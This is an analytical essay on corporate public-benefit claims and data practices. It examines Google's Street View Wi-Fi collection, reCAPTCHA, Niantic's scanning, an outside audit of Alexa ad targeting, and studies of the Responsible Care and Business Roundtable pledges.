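The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator of radio and telecommunications, opened its own inquiry in late 2010. It published its report in April 2012 with long passages blacked out. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, requested the full text, and Google then released a version that concealed only people's names.

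The full report contradicted the idea that the data collection was a programming accident. One engineer, whom the FCC called "Engineer Doe", had deliberately written the software to record payload data. He was not a full-time member of the Street View team, and wrote the software under a Google policy that let employees spend a fifth of their time on their own projects.

He thought the data might be useful for other Google services. In October 2006 he gave the whole Street View team a design document in which he noted that Google would be logging it. He had considered privacy, but reasoned that a moving car would not stay near any one person for long and that users of Google's services would never see the raw data. He also left himself a reminder to discuss privacy with one of Google's lawyers, but that discussion seems never to have happened.

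He told at least two colleagues directly, one of them a senior manager. Other engineers worked on the code, and five of them installed it in the cars. Computerwoche quotes the FCC's conclusion that team members had "wide access" to both the document and the code in 2007 and 2008. Yet the managers and other staff who spoke to the FCC all said they had not learned about the payload data until April or May 2010. The Los Angeles Times' *Google releases FCC report on Street View probe* gives several of their explanations.

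| Who | Connection to the plan | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Street View managers | Received the design document | They had not read it |
| A senior manager | Approved the document | He had approved it before the engineer wrote it |
| An engineer on the team | Received the document | He did not remember any mention of payload data |
| An engineer who worked closely with Doe | Checked the code line by line for bugs | He did not notice that it captured payload data |

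Google later released sworn declarations from nine people, most of whom appear to be engineers. One had checked the code's syntax and said reviewing the design document "was not part of my duties", according to a New York Times report carried by NDTV. A Google spokeswoman conceded there had been a "process breakdown".

These statements deserve more weight than a press release because lying under oath is a crime. But many of them concern what someone read or remembered, and it is very hard to prove that a person does remember a document. The engineer was the witness best placed to contradict them, but he used his constitutional right not to testify against himself.

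### The fine and Google's reply

The FCC fined Google $25,000 for obstructing the inquiry, but not for collecting the data. The agency accused the company of delaying its search for emails, failing to identify employees and refusing to verify that its answers were complete. It also said Google had withheld an email in which the engineer openly discussed his review of payload data with a senior manager.

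Google denied impeding the FCC's investigation but paid the fine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google says it did not impede Street View probe; DOJ probe done*, the company wrote that it had acted in good faith and was paying to put the investigation behind it. It added that the Justice Department had reviewed the key documents and decided not to bring a wiretapping case. MarTech's *Unredacted FCC Report Shows Google’s “Wi-Spy” Consumer Data Capture Was Intentional* also reports Google's complaint that the FCC itself had gone silent for 83 days at one point and 52 days at another. An FCC spokeswoman replied that by promising to pay, Google had "rightly admitted wrongdoing". That reading was doubtful, since Google's letter explicitly rejected the premise of the fine.

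A $25,000 penalty is negligible for a company of Google's size, so paying it is weak evidence of guilt. The sum is also too small to discourage anyone from obstructing the next inquiry.

On the main issue, the FCC found no proven violation, for three reasons. There was no clear precedent for applying the relevant section of the Communications Act to Wi-Fi. The federal wiretapping law exempts communications that are "readily accessible to the general public", which might cover an unencrypted network. The FCC also said it could not answer significant factual questions without the engineer's testimony. EPIC's *FCC Investigation of Google Street View* objected that the agency had never examined the American payload data itself and had relied on Google's description.

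Google's spokespeople summarized this as a finding that the company had not broken the law. That overstates it, because the FCC had left factual questions open. But regulators in France, South Korea, New Zealand, Britain, Canada and Spain found that Google had breached their countries' data protection laws, and France fined it €100,000. In the United States, an appeals court allowed a group of users to sue under the wiretapping law, but the case never went to trial.

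In March 2013 Google agreed with 38 states and the District of Columbia to pay $7 million, destroy the payload data and stop collecting it through Street View without notice and consent. The parties to the users' case settled in 2018 for $13 million. The settlement covered an estimated 60 million people, so dividing the whole sum equally would have given each about 22 cents. Verifying claims was also impractical. A court-appointed expert had spent three years searching the data for 18 named plaintiffs, apparently without a conclusive result. The money left after fees and expenses went to privacy organizations.

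The 2013 agreement came six years after the cars started recording. Unlike the launch announcements, it contains a restraint claim that outsiders can enforce.

### Company strategy or an unsupervised engineer

EPIC read the FCC report as showing that Google intercepted private communications intentionally and for business purposes. The engineer did act intentionally and with a business purpose. Whether Google did too depends on which people count as Google, a question that also arose with Honda's managers in Los Angeles and Japan.

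The evidence suggests that collecting payload data was not company strategy, because nobody at Google seems to have been waiting to use it. The engineer once went through the data to find which websites people visited often, thinking this might show how much they used Google search. He dropped the idea when a colleague on the search quality team told him that it had no use or value. Google told the FCC that it had never used the data in any product, and no investigator seems to have found a product that used it.

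Conspirators would also be unlikely to send their plan to an entire team with a reminder to consult a lawyer. But the engineer is hard to call "rogue", because he told his colleagues what he was doing and they installed his software.

Laboratorium's *Google's Wardriving* (2012), a blog post by the law professor James Grimmelmann, blames the managers. Grimmelmann thought the engineer had considered the ethics more carefully than most programmers do, and noted that the engineer seemed to have read legal scholarship on recording Wi-Fi signals from a car. He thought the manager who approved a document before it existed had completely misunderstood what a review is for. According to a Guardian report reprinted by Raw Story (2012), the FCC called Google's supervision of the project "minimal" and said that apparently nobody had carefully reviewed the code or the design document.

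That is the most convincing reading of the evidence. Fleischer came close to accepting it in 2012, when he told the British regulator that a few people had missed "red flags" in documents and emails. But he also said that Google had not identified any senior manager whom the engineer had briefed, which is hard to reconcile with the FCC's finding that the engineer told one. The missing testimony could still change this reading.

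A failure of supervision is not much of an excuse. Nobody senior had wanted people's passwords on Google's disks, but that made those people no better off. Such a failure also makes a company's assurances less reliable, because an honest executive can give a false assurance about data if he doesn't know what his company's software is doing. Fleischer's statement in April 2010 was false, and there is no good evidence that he knew it was.

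Google built the database of routers deliberately. Fleischer said in 2012 that the purpose of the Wi-Fi collection was to identify access points for location services. Google did not announce this second purpose at the launch, when both announcements presented Street View as a way to look at streets. The database is therefore a clearer case of mixed motives than the payload data. The stated purpose was not a pretext, because Google did want the photographs and published them.

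### reCAPTCHA: from old books to house numbers

Google also used its Street View photographs in reCAPTCHA, a test that began as a way to digitize books. Luis von Ahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University launched it in 2007. Like similar tests, it kept automated programs off websites by asking visitors to type distorted text, but it showed two words when one would have been enough.

The software had the correct answer for the first word and used it to check that the visitor was human. The second word came from a scanned page, and text-recognition programs had failed to read it. If a visitor got the first word right, the system treated the answer to the second as probably right too, and it accepted a reading once enough visitors agreed. The inventors reported in *Science* in 2008 that people had deciphered more than 440 million words this way in about a year. So the benefit claim was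 true, and websites also got a working security test.

Google bought reCAPTCHA in 2009 and said it would use the system to help digitize books and newspapers. In 2012 it confirmed that it was experimenting with Street View images. Some visitors saw a photograph of a house number beside the usual distorted word, and their answers could help Google place addresses correctly on its maps. Google also said it wanted to learn whether such images would help stop automated abuse.

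The new use looks emergent, in Mintzberg and Waters's terms, and it would be unreasonable to call the book project a pretext for it. The inventors were at a university, the transcriptions were real, and the new use appeared only after a company with millions of photographs of houses had bought the system.

Visitors knew they were typing a number, but most had no way of knowing what it was for, and they couldn't refuse without giving up on the website. A Massachusetts woman sued Google in 2015, arguing that it was profiting from unpaid work. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, unpersuaded that people would have refused to type one more word if they had known. The judge was probably right about most people. This reuse was fairly harmless, since the task took seconds and revealed nothing private about the person doing it.

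### Pokémon Go and the scans

John Hanke ran Keyhole, the 3-D mapping company that Google bought in October 2004, and then led Google's mapping division. In 2010 he started Niantic, the company behind the game Pokémon Go, inside Google. Niantic became independent in 2015.

Pokémon Go came out in July 2016. Players walk to real places, such as statues and murals, to collect items and catch creatures that appear on their phones. Niantic presented the game as a way to get people exercising outdoors and meeting each other. The game also had open commercial aims. Players could buy items, and McDonald's paid to have its Japanese restaurants appear as locations in the game.

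The claim about exercise was true for a while. In a study of young American adults published in the *BMJ* in December 2016, Howe and colleagues found that players took about 955 extra steps a day in the first week. The effect had disappeared by the sixth. That is disappointing for public health, but it doesn't suggest that anyone had been dishonest about the aim.

By 2021 Niantic was also inviting players to scan places. A player might walk around a statue while filming it with a phone, then upload the video for a reward in the game. Niantic said the scans would help it build three-dimensional maps for augmented reality, in which a phone shows virtual objects as if they were part of the scene. Players could decline to scan and keep playing as before.

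In November 2024 Niantic described a "large geospatial model". The company's existing system could work out a phone's position and direction by comparing the camera view with stored scans of the same place, but it worked badly if nobody had filmed the place from that side. A model trained on many places can fill some of the gap. For example, training on images of the backs of thousands of churches lets it produce a reasonable estimate of the back of a church that players have filmed only from the front. Niantic trained the model on about 30 billion images. When the announcement caused alarm, the company stressed that scanning was voluntary and that just playing the game did not train the model.

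In 2025 Niantic sold its games to Scopely, a Saudi-owned game company, for $3.5 billion. Hanke kept the mapping technology in a new company, Niantic Spatial. In March 2026 news came that the technology was helping delivery robots find their way. Satellite positioning can be wrong by many meters among tall buildings, so a robot relying on it alone could go to the wrong door.

The most contentious reports, from June 2026, linked Niantic Spatial's technology to military drone navigation through Vantor, a satellite-imagery company that works with governments and was formerly part of Maxar. A drone that can recognize what its camera sees can navigate without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam.

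The claim that children playing Pokémon Go trained weapons goes further than those reports. It would be true only if Vantor were using a model or map that contains players' scans, and the military system depended on it. Niantic Spatial could be working with Vantor on navigation while supplying only software, or only data from other sources. Scans of murals and statues at eye level may also be of little use to an aircraft. The link between the companies is a good reason to ask Niantic Spatial exactly what it has shared, but it does not show that any particular player's video has reached a drone.

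### Agreeing to a scan and agreeing to later uses

Players' consent to the scanning itself was unusually clear, because they had to go to a place, choose the task, film for a while and upload the result. The scans were not collected in secret, unlike the emails that Street View cars recorded without people's knowledge.

Consent to the later uses is much weaker. Someone who uploaded a scan in 2021 could have expected it to appear in a map for games, because Niantic had said so, but she had little reason to expect its use for delivery robots and even less to expect military use. Niantic's terms gave the company broad rights over what players uploaded and probably permit many uses. The license determines what Niantic may legally do with the data, but players' acceptance of it is poor evidence that they had these uses in mind.

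Some of the objections are also about what the data is used for rather than about privacy. A person who films a public fountain may not want her video to help build a military system, even if it reveals almost nothing about her and removing her name would make it harmless by the usual standards of data protection. Anonymity doesn't answer that objection, since she would still be contributing. Her contribution is hard to withdraw, because deleting the video from a company's servers does not remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it.

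The practical remedy would be to ask people for consent again when the purpose changes. That is feasible for a game with accounts, where a message could reach most active players. It would have been harder for reCAPTCHA, whose visitors were mostly anonymous, and nearly impossible for Google to do with the people whose Wi-Fi signals its cars had picked up. A company can also promise at the start to use scans only for games. That promise would rule out customers the company hasn't yet met, so players could learn more from it than from a description of the game's benefits.

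The dates make it doubtful that Pokémon Go was a pretext for mapping from the beginning. Scanning arrived years after the game, and the large model came later still. Hanke's career makes it likely that he saw the value of maps early on, and Niantic may well have had mixed motives in 2016, but a founder's old job is weak evidence of a plan. Showing that the company launched the game to collect images would take something like a dated memo from before July 2016, and the public record contains nothing of that kind.

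## Smart speakers: device measurements and internal accounts

Amazon announced the Echo, a speaker that people control by talking to its voice assistant, Alexa, on November 6, 2014. In the launch text, as reproduced in iClarified's *Amazon Announces 'Amazon Echo' Speaker With Built-In Personal Assistant* (2014), Amazon invited customers to ask for information, music, news and weather. *Forget Siri, Amazon now brings you Alexa* (Lorenzetti, 2014) gave the examples of playing Taylor Swift and adding ice cream to a shopping list.

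The stated purpose was convenience, and it has hardly changed. Amazon (2026) still describes its newest Alexa devices as making daily life easier. The company was also open about wanting people to shop by voice. Amazon (2015) advertised, when it began selling the Echo to everyone in June 2015, that customers could reorder snacks or duct tape, and that Alexa might suggest a product if it found nothing suitable in their past orders.

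Amazon later promoted Alexa as a help to older and disabled people. In 2019 it introduced a feature that lets blind people hold a grocery item up to an Echo's camera and hear what it is. In 2021 it started Alexa Together, a paid service for families looking after an older relative, which it closed in 2024. Voice-controlled lights are very useful to people who can't easily reach a switch. But Amazon never said the Echo existed to solve a problem on the scale of road deaths, so its public-benefit claim was much weaker than Google's for self-driving cars.

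The Echo also plainly does what Amazon said it would, so there is little to test about its functions. The doubtful claims are about how Amazon would limit its use of data from a microphone in people's homes.

### What Amazon said about recordings

In 2015 Amazon said that software on the Echo listens for a "wake word", usually "Alexa", and that the device lights up and sends audio to Amazon's servers only after detecting that word. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* still gives that assurance, and adds that customers can review and delete their recordings.

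Advertising was a separate worry. In 2018 The New York Times' *Hey, Alexa, What Can You Hear?* described patent applications from Amazon and Google for devices that could monitor more of what people say and do. One Amazon patent covered detecting a cold from someone's voice and advertising cough drops to them. Amazon said in a statement to ABC News, carried by Good Morning America, "We do not use customers' voice recordings for targeted advertising." It added that patents explore possibilities and do not necessarily reflect its products. The point about patents is fair, since companies patent many things they never build.

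### How the audit worked

Ten researchers at American universities ran the most thorough outside test of these assurances, reported in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2023). Encryption hides the contents of an Echo's traffic, and outsiders can't follow the data once it reaches Amazon, so the researchers gave Amazon information they had chosen and checked whether the advertising changed.

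The researchers created nine simulated users, or *personas*, each with its own Amazon account, Echo, browser profile and internet address. Each persona had a single interest, such as fashion, pets, dating or religion. For each interest, they installed the 50 most-reviewed "skills", which are Alexa apps made by other companies. A synthetic voice then spoke each skill's sample commands. A tenth persona, the control, had an Echo and an Amazon account but installed no skills and gave no commands.

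The researchers used a router to record which companies' servers the speakers contacted. They also used each persona's browser, logged in to Amazon, to visit 200 websites that auction advertising space as a page loads. The bids on these sites pass through the visitor's browser, where the researchers could record them. Advertisers usually bid more for a visitor they know something about, so higher bids suggest that they have information about the persona.

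All ten personas visited the same sites at the same times. They visited 6 times after the researchers installed the skills and 25 times after the synthetic voice had used them. The researchers counted only ad slots that loaded for every persona.

### What the researchers found in the traffic and the auctions

Of the 450 skills, 446 contacted Amazon and four failed to load. Only 31 contacted outside companies, and outside advertising and tracking services received 1.5% of the traffic. This was less visible tracking than earlier researchers had found on smart televisions. But Amazon interprets every command before passing anything to a skill, so it can know nearly everything people ask.

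Installing skills made no clear difference to the bids, but using them did. The ratios below come from the bids Iqbal and colleagues recorded after the personas gave commands. The last column shows whether the difference was statistically significant after correcting for nine comparisons.

| Persona | Median bid, as a multiple of the control's | Average bid, as a multiple of the control's | Significant? |
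|---|---|---|---|
| Pets & Animals | 5.2 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Religion & Spirituality | 4.0 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Connected Car | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Dating | 3.3 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Navigation & Trip Planners | 3.3 | 1.7 | Yes |
| Fashion & Style | 3.0 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Smart Home | 2.4 | 1.4 | No |
| Wine & Beverages | 2.2 | 2.0 | No |
| Health & Fitness | 1.9 | 2.0 | No |

Median bids in the audit were typically two to five times higher for the personas than for the control, and clearly higher for six of the nine personas. This is a more accurate summary than the audit's best-known figure, that advertisers bid up to 30 times more. That figure compares the highest bids for the Health & Fitness persona with the control's *average* bid. Auctions produce a few very high bids for almost anyone, so the fair comparison would be with the control's highest bids. Health & Fitness was also one of the three personas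 whose bids overall were not significantly higher than the control's.

All nine comparisons rely on a single control account. If advertisers undervalued that account for an unrelated reason, all nine personas would look valuable beside it. The bids from just before the commands help to rule this out. The control's average bid was the third highest of the ten accounts in the last three visits before the synthetic voice spoke, and the second lowest in the first three visits afterwards. Three visits on either side of Christmas is a small sample, but the change is in the direction the researchers' explanation predicts.

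The control also gave no commands. The bids therefore show that using Alexa skills raises a person's value to advertisers, but not that advertisers knew each person's interests, such as pets or cars. Advertisers may simply value an active account more than an idle one.

*Your Echos are Heard* (Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, had three more comparison personas, which had no Echo history and had instead browsed popular websites about health, science or computers. In 26 of 27 comparisons, bids for the Echo personas did not differ significantly from bids for these web personas, and one significant result in 27 is about what chance would produce. This suggests that talking to Alexa exposed people to about as much targeting as ordinary browsing did, although failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none.

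### Interests, advertisements and privacy policies

Amazon's own files are stronger evidence than the auctions because they list the interests Amazon assigned, so nobody has to infer them from prices. Customers can request the data Amazon holds about them, and the researchers did so for their personas. Amazon had listed the Fashion & Style persona as interested in fashion and beauty products, and the Smart Home persona as interested in home and kitchen goods. It could do this without involving another company. The guesses were crude, though. Amazon listed the Health & Fitness persona as interested in electronics and do-it-yourself tools, and it returned no interests for six of the nine personas.

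The advertisements themselves were less informative. Of 20,210 advertisements, the researchers examined 255 from Amazon and 79 from companies whose skills they had installed. None of the 79 appeared only to the persona with the matching skill. A few of Amazon's seemed to match a persona's skills, such as one for a dehumidifier that appeared seven times to the persona with an air-quality skill. But Amazon also advertised its Kindle e-reader 14 times, only to the Religion & Spirituality persona and for no obvious reason, so some of the apparent matches could be chance.

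The researchers also looked for signs that Amazon was passing data on. They found that 41 outside companies matched their browser identifiers with Amazon's, a practice called cookie syncing that lets companies recognize the same visitor. Those 41 companies also synced with 247 others. For most personas, the companies that synced with Amazon bid more than those that did not. But their average bid was also about three times higher than the other companies' for the control, which had given Alexa no commands, so data from Alexa can't be the only reason they bid more.

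People had little chance of learning about this from published policies. Only 214 of the 450 skills linked to a privacy policy, and 188 of those links worked. Of the policies they led to, 129 did not mention Alexa or Amazon, and just 10 stated clearly that Amazon collects data. Amazon's own policies disclosed that it collected data when people talked to Alexa, but at the time of the research they did not disclose that it used these interactions to choose advertisements.

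### Amazon's response

In statements to The Verge that Podnews reported, Amazon spokesperson Lauren Raemhild confirmed that if someone asks Alexa to order paper towels or play a song, the record of that purchase or song may affect the ads they see on Amazon and elsewhere. But she said that many of the researchers' conclusions rested on "inaccurate inferences or speculation", and that Amazon did not share Alexa requests with advertising networks. IAPP's *Class-action lawsuit alleges Amazon's Alexa uses voice commands to send targeted ads* (2022) reported that customers sued that June based on the audit.

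Amazon's denial could be true even though the bids rose. The Navigation persona's speaker contacted no company except Amazon, yet its bids rose significantly, so the information probably traveled through Amazon. But Amazon could let advertisers target a group, such as people interested in travel, without showing them any user's requests. The audit can't distinguish this from Amazon handing over data, because the researchers couldn't observe what passed between the companies' servers.

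The audit has other limits. The synthetic voice spoke fixed commands and never finished a conversation, and real people may use Alexa differently. The bids come from a few weeks in the winter of 2021–22. The researchers also didn't test whether Echos secretly record conversations, which is what many people fear. Amazon acknowledges that a speaker can record by accident when it mistakes another sound for its wake word (a "false wake"), but this is different from a hidden policy of listening.

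The literal wording of Amazon's 2018 statement about advertising holds up, but the statement could still mislead customers about how much restraint the company was exercising. A record that someone ordered paper towels is not a voice recording, and nobody has shown that Amazon analyzed the sound of people's voices to sell them things. But a customer who heard the statement would reasonably have concluded that talking to Alexa did not affect the ads she saw, and that was false by 2022 at the latest.

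After the preprint came out, Amazon changed its public explanations. In its *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, it now tells customers that a request for paper towels may lead to advertisements for cleaning products, and explains how to turn off this kind of targeting. The researchers made Amazon's disclosure more honest but did not stop the targeting.

### Downstream impact

The best evidence of why Amazon sold the Echo, which device measurements can't show, is a 2024 Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents and interviews with people who knew the business. Kanebridge News reprinted it as *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*.

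Amazon generally sold Echos at or below what they cost to make. It justified this with a measure called *downstream impact*, which a team of economists developed in 2011. The measure credits a product with some of what its buyers later spend elsewhere at Amazon. This made sense for the Kindle, because people who buy an e-reader usually go on to buy e-books. The Echo team claimed part of the revenue from Amazon Music, shopping and Prime, Amazon's membership program.

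Two teams could claim the same revenue. If a household bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick, then paid $100 for Prime, the Echo team might claim $60 of that and the Fire TV team $70, so Amazon's internal figures would show $130 of value from $100 of revenue. The devices team also tended to give managers the top of its estimated range. And anyone making such an estimate has to separate spending that a device caused from spending that would have happened anyway, which is hard when Amazon's most enthusiastic customers are the most likely to buy an Echo.

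Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion from 2017 to 2021. That total also covers Kindles, Fire TV sticks, video doorbells and a home robot that cost over $1 billion to develop, so it doesn't show how much the Echo lost. But former employees were clear that the plan for the Echo had not worked. Customers mostly used it to set alarms and check the weather, and one former senior employee recalled worrying that the company had hired 10,000 people and "built a smart timer". Amazon also limited advertisements on the speakers because customers found them annoying.

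Amazon replied that its devices division had set up many profitable businesses and that more than half of Echo owners had used the speaker to shop. It declined to say how often they shopped or how much they bought.

The evidence for the losses is stronger because it comes from documents. Much of the account of what people were thinking comes from unnamed former employees looking back, and memories of strategy are unreliable. But Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, had stated the strategy publicly in 2019, when he told the Journal that Amazon did not need to make money on the sale because "we make money when people actually use the device".

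Mixed motives explain the Echo best. Amazon wanted both to offer convenience and to get people to spend more later. It disclosed both aims, and there is no sign of a pretext. A skeptic who suspected in 2014 that Amazon was selling a cheap speaker to increase spending would have been right about the plan but wrong to expect it to succeed. Because the plan failed, someone who looked only at results, such as people using the speaker as a kitchen timer, could miss the commercial aim.

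### Speech as training data

Recorded speech also helps companies improve speech recognition, and Google stated that motive most clearly. In April 2007 it launched GOOG-411, a free American telephone line. A caller named a city and a business, and Google's software found the number and connected the call. Phone companies charged for the same service.

That October Marissa Mayer, a Google vice president, told InfoWorld that she was skeptical the line would ever make a profit. She said Google had really started it to get a lot of people talking, so that it could train speech-recognition software for other uses, such as searching videos. Google closed the line in November 2010, when people could already search by voice on their phones.

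Executives rarely explain a hidden benefit this directly. Mayer did so only six months after the launch, so hindsight is not a problem. Google planned this use of the data from the beginning, unlike the later reuse of Pokémon Go players' scans. "Pretext" is too strong a word, because the line did what Google told callers it did, and Google had not told them why it was paying for it. But callers had no reason to think that Google mainly wanted their voices.

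Amazon also trains its systems on recordings, which gives it a reason to keep them. In May 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked it to delete them. They also alleged that it had kept some written transcripts after parents asked for them to be deleted. Amazon had told parents they could delete this data. It agreed to pay $25 million and change how it deletes children's data, but denied breaking the law.

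Because Amazon settled, no court decided whether the accusations were true. If they were, Amazon broke a restraint claim rather than just making a narrow one. That would not prove that anyone at Amazon meant to deceive parents, since a badly designed deletion system that missed copies in other databases would have the same result.

Amazon now discloses that deletion still has limits. After a customer deletes her recordings and transcripts, Amazon may keep records of her product searches and of what Alexa did for her. It may also keep using systems it has already trained on her data.

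### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

For a few years, some customers could have an Echo process their commands on the device, so that no audio went to Amazon's servers. Amazon ended this option on March 28, 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*, the company justified the change by saying that its new generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers and that less than 0.03% of customers used the option.

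The first reason is plausible for the new features, since large AI models need far more computing power than a speaker has. It is less convincing for timers and light switches, which these Echos already handled without sending audio. Amazon could have kept the option for customers who didn't want the new features, though maintaining two systems for so few people would have cost money.

The 0.03% figure is weak evidence that customers didn't care, because the option worked on only three models, only in the United States and only in English. If Amazon counted all Alexa customers, most of them could not have chosen it. The share of eligible customers who used it would be a better measure of demand, but Amazon did not give that number.

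Amazon moved the people affected to a setting called "Don't save recordings". This protects them less, because the audio still goes to Amazon, which deletes it after processing. Amazon keeps the transcript for 30 days after the customer's last request in the conversation.

Amazon did not break a promise by ending the option, because it had never committed to keeping it, just as Google had never committed to keeping its maps free. But customers who bought an Echo because of the option lost their reason for buying it.

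### Advertising in Alexa+

Alexa+, the generative AI version of the assistant, has given Amazon another chance to earn money from conversations. By June 2026, Amazon was selling "Conversational Ads" on Alexa+, according to Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026). If a customer asks to see mirrorless cameras, the results can include a sponsored camera, which she can tell Alexa to add to her cart. Amazon automatically enrolls advertisers who already run sponsored campaigns. It tells advertisers that a customer who asks for the best lamp for a child's room has stated her "intent, context, and preference" out loud.

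Later that month Amazon introduced advertisements that can complete a sale. Amazon Ads' *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026) gives the example of a customer who sees a Papa Johns advertisement on an Echo with a screen. Alexa, which has learned her favorite toppings from past conversations, offers to order a large pepperoni pizza.

These advertisements don't contradict what Amazon said in 2014 or 2015, when it openly encouraged shopping on the Echo and never promised to keep advertising off it. The timing suggests that losses influenced the decision to run them. Amazon had previously held back advertisements because they bothered people, but after Andy Jassy became chief executive in 2021, he reviewed the profitability of each business and pressed the Alexa team to find new revenue. Amazon has wanted to make money from Echo owners since the product launched, but it now seems willing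 to irritate them more to do so.

Joining Alexa+ also changes some privacy defaults. Amazon turns on a mode that lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word, although the device still signals when it is recording. Customers can opt out of interest-based ads, but they will still get other ads, and the setting does not cover Amazon Music or Fire TV, even when customers use them through Alexa.

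Amazon may also give the companies that make skills relevant details from a customer's conversations. In Amazon's example, it tells a music service that a customer has been discussing snorkeling gear and beaches, so that the service can build her a vacation playlist. In 2022 Raemhild said that Amazon did not give personal information to outside skills without the customer's consent. That is still true only if signing up for Alexa+ counts as consent to this sharing.

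## Statistical studies of companies that made public-interest pledges

Three famous ventures can't show how often companies keep their word, and none of them can be compared with a company that was otherwise the same but made no public-spirited claims.

Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing many companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that did not. If signatories behaved better than the others before they signed, a pledge helps identify better-behaved companies, even if it changed nothing. If signatories improved faster than the others after signing, the pledge may have changed their behavior.

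### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The American chemical industry had lost the public's trust when it started a program called Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

The main trade association required its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes described procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could arguably satisfy by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

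King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut pollution faster than non-members, using a federal inventory of the toxic emissions that factories must report. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. These belonged to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each facility by how far its yearly emissions were above or below the level they estimated was normal for its size and industry.

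In 1990, members were dirtier than comparable non-members. Over the next six years, they also improved more slowly relative to their industries, by about 0.045 of a standard deviation a year.

King and Lenox also compared the pace of emissions cuts before and after the program began. Before 1990, members of the trade association and other firms were cutting emissions at about the same rate, after adjusting for size and other differences. From 1990, non-members' annual cuts grew by about 11 percentage points, while members' grew by only about 2. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully say that their industry was getting cleaner, and Responsible Care would have looked like a success without the comparison to non-members.

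The evidence that members did no better is stronger than the evidence that they did worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, before and after it joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because most members joined at the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would have made them look dirtier.

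The codes also covered safety, and the program seems to have worked better at preventing accidents than at reducing emissions. In two studies from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared participating plants with similar plants outside the program. They estimated that participation raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, which supports King and Lenox, but reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A chemical company already has strong reasons to prevent explosions, so it may follow an unenforced safety code while neglecting a pollution code.

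### The Business Roundtable statement

The Business Roundtable is an association of chief executives of large American companies. From 1997 it held that companies exist principally to serve their shareholders. On August 19, 2019, it published a new statement in which 181 chief executives committed to delivering value to all their companies' *stakeholders*, including employees, customers, suppliers and communities.

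For *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) read the governance documents of 128 signatories that were US public companies to see whether they had treated the statement as a real change of policy. Within two years, 105 of them had updated their governance guidelines, in which a board typically explains whose interests it serves. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most said that signing had not required any change.

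Bebchuk and Tallarita had earlier asked signatories whether their boards had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that disclosed this, 47 said the chief executive had signed without board approval, according to a critical letter from the State Financial Officers Foundation (2024). Only about three in ten signatories responded, but Bebchuk and Tallarita argued in The Wall Street Journal (2020) that there was no reason to think the others were more likely to have asked their boards.

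Joshua Bolten, the Roundtable's president, and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, both disputed what Bebchuk and Tallarita inferred from this. An article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2020) pointed out that the inference depends on a theory about what chief executives would have done if they had meant the pledge. A chief executive who believed her company already treated its workers and customers well would have had no new policy to propose to the board. Bolten wrote on the first anniversary that companies had "held to their commitments".

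Bebchuk and Tallarita's classification of some companies' guidelines is also debatable. They classed Johnson & Johnson's guidelines as putting shareholders first because the guidelines tell directors to act in shareholders' long-term interests. But the same guidelines begin by referring to the company's Credo, which recognizes responsibilities to customers, employees and communities.

If signatories were already treating stakeholders well, they should have had better records than similar companies. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) tested this by comparing 141 signatories with 3,961 other listed companies, giving more weight to those that resembled the signatories in market value, profitability and other respects. The main comparison used 2018 and 2020, the years on either side of the statement. The study took its data on violations from a database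 of federal penalties above $5,000.

| Outcome | Signatories compared with similar companies | Relative change after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation in a year | 21.2 percentage points more likely | None detected |
| Labor violation | 14.3 points more likely | None detected |
| Environmental violation | 10.8 points more likely | None detected |
| Carbon emissions per dollar of revenue, from operations and purchased energy | Higher | None detected |
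| Federal lobbying | About 4.4 times the spending | None detected |
| Major settlements over wages or discrimination | No clear difference | None detected |
| Chief executive's pay and board independence | No clear difference | None detected |

About 54% of companies in the weighted sample had a violation in a given year, so the gap implies that roughly 65% of signatories and 44% of similar companies had one.

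Company size may explain part of that gap. A retailer with thousands of stores is very likely to receive at least one penalty in a year, even if each store is well run, and few companies outside the list of signatories are as large as Walmart. Raghunandan and Rajgopal got similar results when they matched companies on number of employees instead of market value, which partly answers this objection, but the very largest companies may have no close matches. The objection applies less to the carbon result, which measures emissions per dollar of revenue. Inspectors may also visit famous companies more often and so find more of their violations.

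Violations are poor evidence of motive, since a fine over an unguarded machine may reflect a decision by a plant manager who had never heard of the Roundtable. But the defense was that these companies already treated stakeholders well, which is a claim about conduct. On this evidence, that claim looks false for signatories as a group.

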